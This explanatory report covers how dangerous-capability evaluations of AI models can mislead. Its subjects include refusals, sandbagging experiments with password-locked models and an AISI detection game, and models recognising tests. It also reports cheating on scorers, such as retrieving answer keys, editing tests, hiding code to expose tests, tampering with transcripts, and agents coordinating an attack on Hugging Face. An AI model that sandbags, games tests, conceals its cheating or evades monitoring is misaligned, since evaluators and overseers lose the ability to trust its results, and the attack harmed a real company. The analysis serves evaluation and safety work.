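There is often good reason to doubt that a model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, because models refuse questions for their content. If a model gets 75% right on 60 questions about ordinary laboratory technique and refuses 40 about dangerous pathogens, the 75% measures only its knowledge of ordinary technique. If the pathogen questions are harder and it would get only 25% of them right, its score on all 100 questions would be 55%. If it knows pathogens unusually well and would get 90% right, its score would be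 81%. With a pass mark of 60%, the model would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

Evaluators should therefore publish the range along with the corrected score, and call the result inconclusive if the pass mark falls inside the range. The width of the range equals the refusal rate, so the score is fairly certain if a model refuses 5% of the questions but almost entirely uncertain if it refuses 90%. Two models are harder to compare because they may refuse different questions. Evaluators can compare them on the questions that neither refused, but those will tend to be the milder ones.

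### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

In April 2026 SecureBio had a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with the filter that normally screens biological content turned off. It ran four question sets on the newer version, repeating each at least ten times, and two sets of agent tasks. Three biologists with PhDs also spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the two versions.

GPT-5.5 refused very few of the questions, but several of the models it was up against refused many.

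| Question set | GPT-5.5's score | GPT-5.5's refusals | Models with a higher corrected score, and their refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | None | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4 (over 50%) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 (about 16% each) |

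Every model that outscored GPT-5.5 had refused a sizeable share of the questions. These models may be more capable, but their scores would also be higher if they had refused the questions they were likely to get wrong. On World Class Bio, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the roughly 84% of questions it answered. If it had answered all of them, its score could have been anywhere from 48% to 64%. GPT-5.5's 53.2% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is more capable. For Opus 4 on the human pathogen questions, the range is more than 90 points wide.

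Some of the refusals may have come from filters outside the models. SecureBio also tested whether models refuse the right requests, and in that test GPT-5.4's refusals included those made by its safety filters. GPT-5.5 had no such filters during the assessment, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how accurately the model would refuse requests once released.

GPT-5.5 refused much more often on the agent tasks, but many of its refusals still gave away part of the solution. On a task that tested whether it could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use, it wholly or partly refused 23% of the time but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. Another set of tasks covered nine steps in designing a protein that could be used for good or harm. In every run of the planning step, the model said it refused, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" plan that met many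 of the original requirements.

This undermines both ways of scoring refusals. The planning step has no corrected score, because excluding refused runs leaves none to count. A raw score that automatically gives refused runs zero would leave out the help the model gave in them. In three of the nine steps, the average score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, so some refused runs must have earned marks. Evaluators therefore need to grade whatever follows a refusal, as SecureBio did. In the example of 100 questions, the lower limit of 45% holds only if the 40 refusals contain nothing useful.

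Refusals also limited the expert sessions. Two of the three biologists struggled to establish how much the model knew about their own areas of virology because it declined so many of their questions. SecureBio hadn't systematically tested whether a determined user could get past those refusals, and concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

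### Test without the safeguards

Turning off the filter, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, removes only one safeguard, because the model may also have learned to refuse during training. Testing a helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse, avoids those refusals too.

In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, later versions of the model scored lower than earlier ones on three tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because they refused more often. The helpful-only version refused none of these tasks and scored highly. Without the data on refusals, the lower scores could have meant that the model had lost some ability or had started to hide it.

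A model that never refuses can still underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by AISI, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities and then trained them again to answer harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the abilities stayed hidden, and scores on most other tests went down. A low score from a helpful-only version may therefore mean that the extra training damaged it. Evaluators can check for damage by giving it and the ordinary version the same harmless tasks. If it does clearly worse on those, its failures on dangerous tasks are weak evidence of inability.

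### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers don't have a supply of ordinary models known to be sandbagging, so they make artificial ones to test their methods on. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model when it didn't. Because the researchers knew the password, they could measure a model's full ability and see how much of it a method recovered without the password.

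For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject often unlocked performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. A password-locked model trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed the weaker model but never recovered its own full ability, however many answers it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 Anthropic evaluation, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples produced by an earlier Claude. The need for high-quality examples is also a problem for evaluating dangerous tasks in general, because few people can write expert examples and not all of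 those people should.

Evaluators without good examples can instead reward a model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model gave too few correct answers to reward. The experiment provides little evidence about prompting, because the researchers did not try to build models that would resist prompting. *The Elicitation Game* provides better evidence, and ranked prompting below fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes newer artificial cases that are more resistant to both methods.

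In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. Taylor and colleagues made the problem more realistic by turning it into a game. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The other three did not, though two of them behaved oddly in ways that might look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

At first the blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts (records of what a model did), try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. It judged only one model correctly. It wrote that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but Cedar was sandbagging (hiding its abilities) on a wide range of tests. Nothing in the transcripts revealed this, and prompting made Cedar harder to identify because it raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging by more than it raised Cedar's. Even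 apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores. Prompting did raise the score of Oak, the other sandbagging model, by eight points on a set of hacking challenges, which led the team to suspect it correctly.

The internal signals were more informative. The team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception inside a model. The probes flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also gave false alarms on other models, so the team didn't trust the results enough to act on them.

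The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test fully restored its hidden performance on that test. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak, but the researchers later found that training on one example raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training had done more than remove the sandbagging. Fine-tuning also raised the science score of a model that was not sandbagging by 10 points, and the blue team kept suspecting that model. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

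Training on one test also improved Cedar's performance on most of the others. It didn't help Oak, which hid its abilities only on the hacking challenges. Evaluators therefore can't assume that training a model on harmless tasks removes sandbagging on dangerous ones.

Recovering an ability turned out to be easier than proving that a model had hidden it. Evaluators who only need to know what a model can do don't have to work out whether it failed on purpose. They can fine-tune every model on a few correct answers and use the higher score, provided they check that the model hasn't just memorised what it was shown. In the AISI game, most models scored almost 100% at noughts and crosses after seeing one winning game, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves.

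### What the artificial cases show

The AISI game shows that a model can hide much of its ability without leaving signs that experienced people notice in its transcripts. It doesn't show that any ordinary model does this, because the red team trained the behaviour in directly, as a dishonest developer might. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't reliably sandbag undetected without such training, though they say they can't give strong assurances.

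The success of fine-tuning on password-locked models may not carry over to ordinary models either. A password-locked model follows a fixed rule, which a little training seems to be enough to overwrite. A model that underperformed because of its own goals might perform well in what looked like training and keep underperforming elsewhere. It might also be easier to catch, since it would have to reason about when to hold back and might do so in writing. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, though they too were eventually unlocked.

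The AISI game also had a very small sample, with only one blue team and two sandbagging models, both made from the same base model. If fine-tuning worked on half of all such models, it would still work on both of these a quarter of the time. The game therefore doesn't give evaluators the detection rate they need to calculate how much evidence a negative result provides.

### When a model recognises a test

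Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, distinguishes two possible effects. The model could underperform on a capability test, or it could behave better than usual and so appear safer than it is. The evidence for changes in behaviour is much stronger than for lower capability scores.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a way of measuring either effect:

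ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often the model does something in test-like conditions, P_D is how often it does the same thing in conditions like ordinary use, and ED is P_T minus P_D. In a hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer concludes that it stays under a 10% limit. If other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in ordinary use and the developer's conclusion is wrong.

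Averaging more runs doesn't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose one model does something every time in a test and never in ordinary use, while another does it half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two conditions, both average 50%. Evaluators can tell the models apart only by measuring each condition separately.

If a model completes a dangerous task during a test, it can do the task, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because recognising the test may have lowered its score. Suppose a model solves 12% of the tasks and the pass mark is 20%. The conclusion that it falls short would be wrong if recognising the test had lowered its score by more than eight points. Nobody can judge how likely that is without some evidence about the size of the effect.

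Vishwarupe and colleagues collect several published findings that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal signals and found signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody measured how the model would have scored on the same problems without those signs, so Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the effect of recognition on its score as unknown.

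A model can also score higher because it recognizes the test. Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, altered a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they added it. This is direct evidence that the model's apparent good behaviour depended partly on its recognising the test.

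Anthropic tried something similar with Opus 4.6 and also measured capability scores. Its researchers recorded how the model's internal signals differed between descriptions of a test and descriptions of an ordinary conversation, then suppressed that difference while the model worked. The model became moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. Its accuracy didn't change significantly on two sets of questions about laboratory protocols and cloning. Suppressing the signals associated with refusal didn't significantly change its accuracy either.

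This is the most relevant evidence so far on whether awareness lowers capability scores, and it shows no such effect. But the questions were multiple-choice questions about practical biology, which Anthropic notes are separate from the dangerous-capability tests its policy requires. A model would have less reason to hold back on them. The suppression was also incomplete. In a separate blackmail scenario, signs of unstated awareness remained fairly common after the same treatment.

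Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 *Risk Report* that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report adds that a model could lower its performance on a dangerous-capability test because a person told it to or because it chose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic is building more realistic tests from records of its staff's work with the models. It also intends to keep some safety arguments that don't depend on the tests being convincing, such as monitoring after release. The summary of its Opus 4.8 system card mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness", but rates the model as better behaved than its predecessor on most measures.

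### Why developers think present scores are genuine

Anthropic gives the fullest published reasons for believing that its models are not sandbagging. For Opus 4.6, it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, unhelpfulness and any sign that the model had considered these. A researcher then reviewed every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for anything concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

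Anthropic also looked for abilities that seemed to disappear during training. Among about 200 tasks, it flagged eight on which an earlier version's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later version's 70th-percentile score, a drop that ordinary variation was unlikely to explain. Three were the weapons tasks where the cause was refusal. Two were AI research tasks on which every version did well, and one was a cyber task affected by a quirk that vanished when the model had more room for text. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the other two, which also concerned weapons, but after a brief look it thought harmless variation was the likely cause.

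Its broader argument is that current models probably couldn't develop a consistent habit of sandbagging without sometimes mentioning it in their reasoning.

The transcript check found no open sandbagging in 1,000 random transcripts, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%, assuming the grader would have caught every case. The limit on all sandbagging is higher if models don't always state their intentions. In a separate test in the same system card, Anthropic gave models a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. If sandbagging showed up in the reasoning at that lower rate, the limit would rise to about 1.2%. If it never showed up, as with Cedar, the check would provide no limit.

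A low overall rate could also hide a problem confined to a few tasks. If 1,000 transcripts were spread evenly over 200 tasks, each task would have only five. If a model held back on the two or three most dangerous tasks, as Oak did on hacking, very few of the sampled transcripts might show it. The search for falling scores would also miss a model that had held back since the earliest version tested, or one whose score stayed level while its real ability grew.

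Anthropic concedes that such checks could easily miss subtle, unstated sandbagging, and that this concern may grow as models improve. Its Alignment Science Blog similarly says that even if a model doesn't mention being evaluated, that is far from enough to rule out evaluation awareness.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and thought several of the report's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it would have been less confident in its own conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Public use is a sensible check for hidden abilities because many people try things that no evaluator thought of. But developers can't get that evidence before release, when they have to decide which safeguards the model needs.

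## Score the runs and check the successes

Successes need as much checking as failures. The scoring method may have accepted a wrong answer, or the model may have reached the right one without using the ability the task tests.

### Marking the answers

The simplest method is to compare the model's answer with a known correct one. This suits multiple-choice questions and capture-the-flag challenges, where the hidden text (the flag) serves as proof that the model broke in. For software tasks, a program runs the model's code and checks what it does. These methods are cheap to run and consistent, but NIST, the US standards agency, notes that a scoring program must capture the evaluator's intent. An evaluator may want to know whether the model fixed a fault, while the program checks only whether the code passes certain tests. To see how often the program's verdicts differ from an evaluator's,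 people can mark a sample of passes and failures by hand without knowing how the program scored them.

Experts can mark answers that have no single correct form, such as advice on a failed experiment, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree, so at least two should mark the same answers independently, without knowing who or what wrote them. A rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and how many marks each item earns, makes their marking more consistent. But a laboratory protocol could earn 18 marks out of 20 and still be useless because it lacks one essential step. Evaluators can test a rubric by asking experts which protocols would work and comparing their judgements with the marks.

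A model grader is a language model that marks answers, usually with a rubric. It can mark thousands of them, but evaluators have to compare its marks with experts' marks on a sample. Simple agreement is a poor measure when successes are rare. If 5% of the answers are correct, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. It is better to measure the two kinds of error separately:

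share marked correct = ps + (1 − p)f

Here p is the true share of correct answers, s is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If s is 95% and f is 10%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 61%, close to its true rate. A model that is right 5% of the time scores 14%, and two-thirds of its recorded successes are false. A grader that works well on an easy benchmark can therefore badly overstate a rare and dangerous ability.

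OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares AI and human judgement on a related job, finding faulty tasks in a benchmark. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks based on changes to real software, and an automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated those 286, and a researcher made the final decisions. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 separately. The review by the agents and researcher found 200 faulty tasks, and the engineers found 249. Where the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

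The largest disagreement was about tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents' route. This fault produces false successes, so the gap is worrying for anyone who uses AI to look for them. The engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, so the comparison doesn't show how many faults the filter missed in the other 445.

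### Tasks that reject correct answers

A faulty task can also cause a real success to be recorded as a failure. Engineers had already screened the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138.

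In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 were all sound, 16.4% of the 500 would be flawed, which is still enough to distort comparisons between the best models. If no honest solution could pass the flawed problems, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and someone could easily have concluded from that slow progress that the models were reaching their limits.

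SWE-bench Verified measures ordinary programming, though OpenAI's safety framework also tracks progress there. The same fault in a hacking test could hide a dangerous ability. Running a known correct solution through the scorer, as the previous section advised, won't reveal the fault if the evaluators wrote the tests around that solution. They also need to score a second solution, written by someone who has seen only the task description.

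OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. After a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation.

### Memorised answers

Contamination means that test items or answers are in the model's training data or accessible to it during the test. OpenAI noticed training-data contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. In one problem, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included that setting and the software version that introduced it, details it could have learned from the published release notes.

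OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its questions to draw out remembered details. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's ID number. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

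The effects of contamination and faulty tests on a model's score can partly cancel out. A model that has memorised the function name a faulty test requires will pass, while an equally skilled model that hasn't will fail, so the difference between their scores reflects memory.

Whether a memorised answer is a false success depends on what the run is claimed to show. Gekker and colleagues point out that when a model remembers a software flaw, its success can still be evidence that it can exploit the flaw, but not that it can discover one. The ability to exploit known flaws may itself be dangerous, for example to a hospital that hasn't installed last year's security updates.

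Evaluators can reduce contamination by writing new tasks and keeping them private. If they publish a test, they can put it behind a password and include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the test from their training data. The canary string works only if developers filter for it.

### Answers found during the test

A model can also find answers while it works, even on a test written after its training ended. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool to search its old evaluation records for such cases and had people confirm the successful ones. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up a solution online in three cases, and o3 had in one. In another case, CAISI had left a flag in a configuration file that the models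 could read.

Turning off the internet stops models from searching for answers online but makes the test somewhat less realistic. As a compromise, evaluators can leave it on and use private tasks with no published solutions. They also have to remove answers from the test environment. Software projects usually keep a history of every change, so if a task is based on a past bug, the history may include the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from these histories.

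Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieving the fix from the project's history or the web, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The score would have dropped much further, to about 32% (37% of 87.1%), if Cursor had simply counted the 63% of successes with retrieved answers as failures. The model could evidently solve many of the problems whose answers it had looked up, so the best remedy for this kind of false success is to block the route to the answer and run the task again.

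### Exploits of the scorer

A model can also pass the scoring program's check without doing the task. In one CAISI hacking test, GPT-4o had to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. It overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the scorer recorded a success. This result doesn't show whether GPT-4o could use the flaw, although the difference might not matter to an attacker who only wanted the server offline. On five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed the tests with changes that didn't properly fix the fault, such as disabling a check.

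CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Models often guessed flags, though never correctly, and edited test files that the scorer restored before marking. Evaluators therefore need to report attempts and successes separately, because only successes inflate the score.

AISI has since measured cheating in its own cyber tests. According to a definition quoted by CyberScoop, it counts as cheating any out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches a goal through a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. Every model AISI tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training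 methods matter a lot. It also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

### How to count cheating: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With METR's usual scaffold, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it.

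The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds honestly in two runs, fails honestly in three, and passes by cheating in five. The success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (two out of five) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

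METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so the score measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, which is what someone relying on its work needs to know. The score can underestimate the model's ability, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have done without cheating. Cursor's experiment suggests that this error can be large.

Excluding the cheating runs gives the success rate in honest runs. Evaluators can treat that as the model's general success rate only if they assume that, without cheating, it would have done equally well in the runs where it cheated. The refusal-corrected score depends on the same assumption about refused questions, and the assumption is doubtful here for a similar reason. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will be the easier ones. In METR's case, excluding the cheating runs also left no data for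 several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide.

If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model passes by any means. But the time horizon is supposed to reflect how long the work takes a person who does it honestly. A model that finds the hidden answer to a 20-hour task may have done something that takes an expert ten minutes, so the resulting horizon has no clear meaning.

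METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours. Two of the numbers are far above that, and the interval around the lowest one extends to 40 hours. All three also depend on METR having detected the cheating. The cheating rate may change with the prompt and the wording of the tasks, so another team could get a different result from the same model.

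The choice of rule also affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. The 270-hour figure would put it far ahead of both.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to the judgment, and the other scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

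### What a void test can still show

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, described in the first section, is the most serious known case of cheating on an evaluation. It happened while OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

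METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the attack did not improve their scores.

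OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that many agents continued for days after finding the correct flag because of what they believed about the scorer. METR's explanation fits that behaviour better. METR's evidence has limits, though, because it relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

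Hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that wanted to learn about the scorer. Impossible tasks seem to have made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Evaluators can remove tasks that nobody has shown to be solvable and give the model an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

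A pass obtained by fooling the scorer is void, but the attack itself is strong evidence of hacking ability because it succeeded against a real company, which AISI's simulated network can only approximate. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish claims that a model can do something under the observed conditions from claims about how often it does it. The attack supports the claim that the model can do this under those conditions, but not a claim about how often it does.

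The conditions were also unusual. Hundreds of agents pooled their work, used a lot of computing power and ran with reduced safeguards, and they found some valid login details exposed on the internet. The attack therefore doesn't show that one agent could do the same alone, or that a gang using the public version could get this much help. Evaluators should record such an event as a separate finding, describe its conditions, and leave the test score void.

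### Looking for false successes

Evaluators usually find cheating by reading transcripts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* says that the institute increasingly uses them alongside pass rates, because they reveal problems that would undermine its claims about a model. Reading a small random sample isn't enough, because if a model cheats in 1% of its runs, someone who reads 50 of them has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating.

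CAISI recommends AI tools that can search every transcript. These tools make mistakes, so people should check the cases they flag and a sample of the rest. It makes sense to have a person read every success that could change the conclusion, such as the first on a task that no earlier model had completed, because there are usually few of these.

The transcripts may also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face case, agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Evaluators need to keep a separate record of the model's actions, stored on a system the model can't reach.

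### What ten runs can prove

Even when every success is genuine, a small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. On AISI's simulated network, one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) of Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten runs, and a later checkpoint did so in six of ten. The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten runs per checkpoint are too few to be confident that it did.

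An exact 95% interval shows which true success rates are compatible with a result. For three successes in ten runs, the lower limit is about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap from about 26% to 65%.

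Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the checkpoints differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Together they had nine successes in 20 runs. If they were equally good, those nine successes could have fallen on any of the 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs out of 20. In 62,120 of those, one checkpoint gets at least six of the nine. The probability of a difference at least this large is therefore

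p = 62,120 / 167,960 = 0.37

The difference could easily be due to chance. Ten runs of each checkpoint are enough to detect only a very large difference, so this result doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need roughly 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the number of steps completed may take fewer runs, because it gives more information per run than pass or fail.

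Reporting that a model "completed" a range is even less informative without the number of successes and attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. "Complete" could describe one success in ten attempts, which would be consistent with a true success rate between 0.3% and 45%, or ten in ten, which would be consistent with a rate of at least 69%.

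Counts matter most when there are no successes, because people are tempted to read zero as proof of inability. A model with success rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, so a model that completes the attack one time in four could plausibly fail all ten. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

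AISI's cyber tasks cost an average of $10 a run, so 299 runs would cost about $3,000, which a developer can easily afford. Runs on a long simulated attack cost more. The bound applies only to the prompt, scaffold and token budget that the evaluators used.

### Uncertainty over runs and over tasks

Running a task more times gives a better estimate of how often the model succeeds on that task, but not of how it would do on others. If AISI ran its simulated attack 1,000 times, it would know Mythos Preview's success rate on that network very precisely, but it would still have tested the model on only one network.

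For a set of m tasks with k runs each, the uncertainty in the average score has two parts:

variance of the score = B/m + W/(mk)

B measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the part that comes from W, while extra tasks reduce both parts.

A model that always solves ten of 20 hacking tasks and never solves the other ten will succeed in 100 of 200 runs if each task is run ten times. An evaluator who treats these as 200 independent results would report a success rate of 50%, give or take 7 percentage points. But there are only 20 independent results, so the margin for hacking tasks in general is about 22 points. Running each task 100 times would not reduce that margin.

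Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can also make a negative result look much stronger than it is. If a model fails all ten runs on each of five tasks, counting them as 50 independent failures gives an upper bound of 6% on its success rate. But if the runs of each task always succeed or fail together, there are only five independent failures, and the model could still solve up to 45% of such tasks.

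Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend calculating intervals by resampling tasks, a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The method works badly with very few tasks, and it can't correct for tasks that don't resemble the real danger.

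They also recommend estimating the uncertainty of model graders separately. In the earlier example, the grader accepted 10% of wrong answers. If that figure comes from five mistakes on a sample of 50 wrong answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. A model with a recorded score of 14% could then have a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 12%, before counting uncertainty over runs or tasks.

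## Compare the model with people

Even a reliable score shows how dangerous an ability is only when evaluators compare it with what people can do. A human baseline, in which people take the same test as the model, can support a claim such as "the model answers virology questions better than most virologists". But a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use to a novice. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps by comparing people who have its help with people who don't. It can support a claim such as "novices finish this work more often with the model".

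According to METR (2026), companies could until recently cite models' below-expert test scores to help rule out biological risks. Models now outscore experts on many of those tests, so companies can no longer rely on that argument, but a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

### Human baselines

"Expert" could mean a biology graduate or someone who has spent ten years on one family of viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. The claim would be much weaker without the detail about specialities, because a virologist may know little about viruses outside their field.

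Specialists often answer only part of a test for this reason, which makes the comparison harder. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model gets 85% of the easy ones right and 45% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. An expert answers only the easy half and gets 80%. The model is ahead by five points on the questions they both answered, but comparing their overall scores puts the expert ahead by 15. Evaluators therefore need to compare the model with each expert on only the questions that expert answered. If experts can skip questions they find difficult, their scores have the same flaw as a model's refusal-corrected score. Short tests also give only a rough estimate of any one person's ability. If an expert would get 40% right in the long run, their score on 20 questions has a margin of error of about 21 points.

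The comparison depends just as much on the time and tools people are given. In the baselines that Zhang et al. used, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. A virologist whose experiment failed might spend a day on the problem and ask a colleague for help. The limits are reasonable for a claim about quick advice, but results obtained under them don't show that the model would beat a laboratory team.

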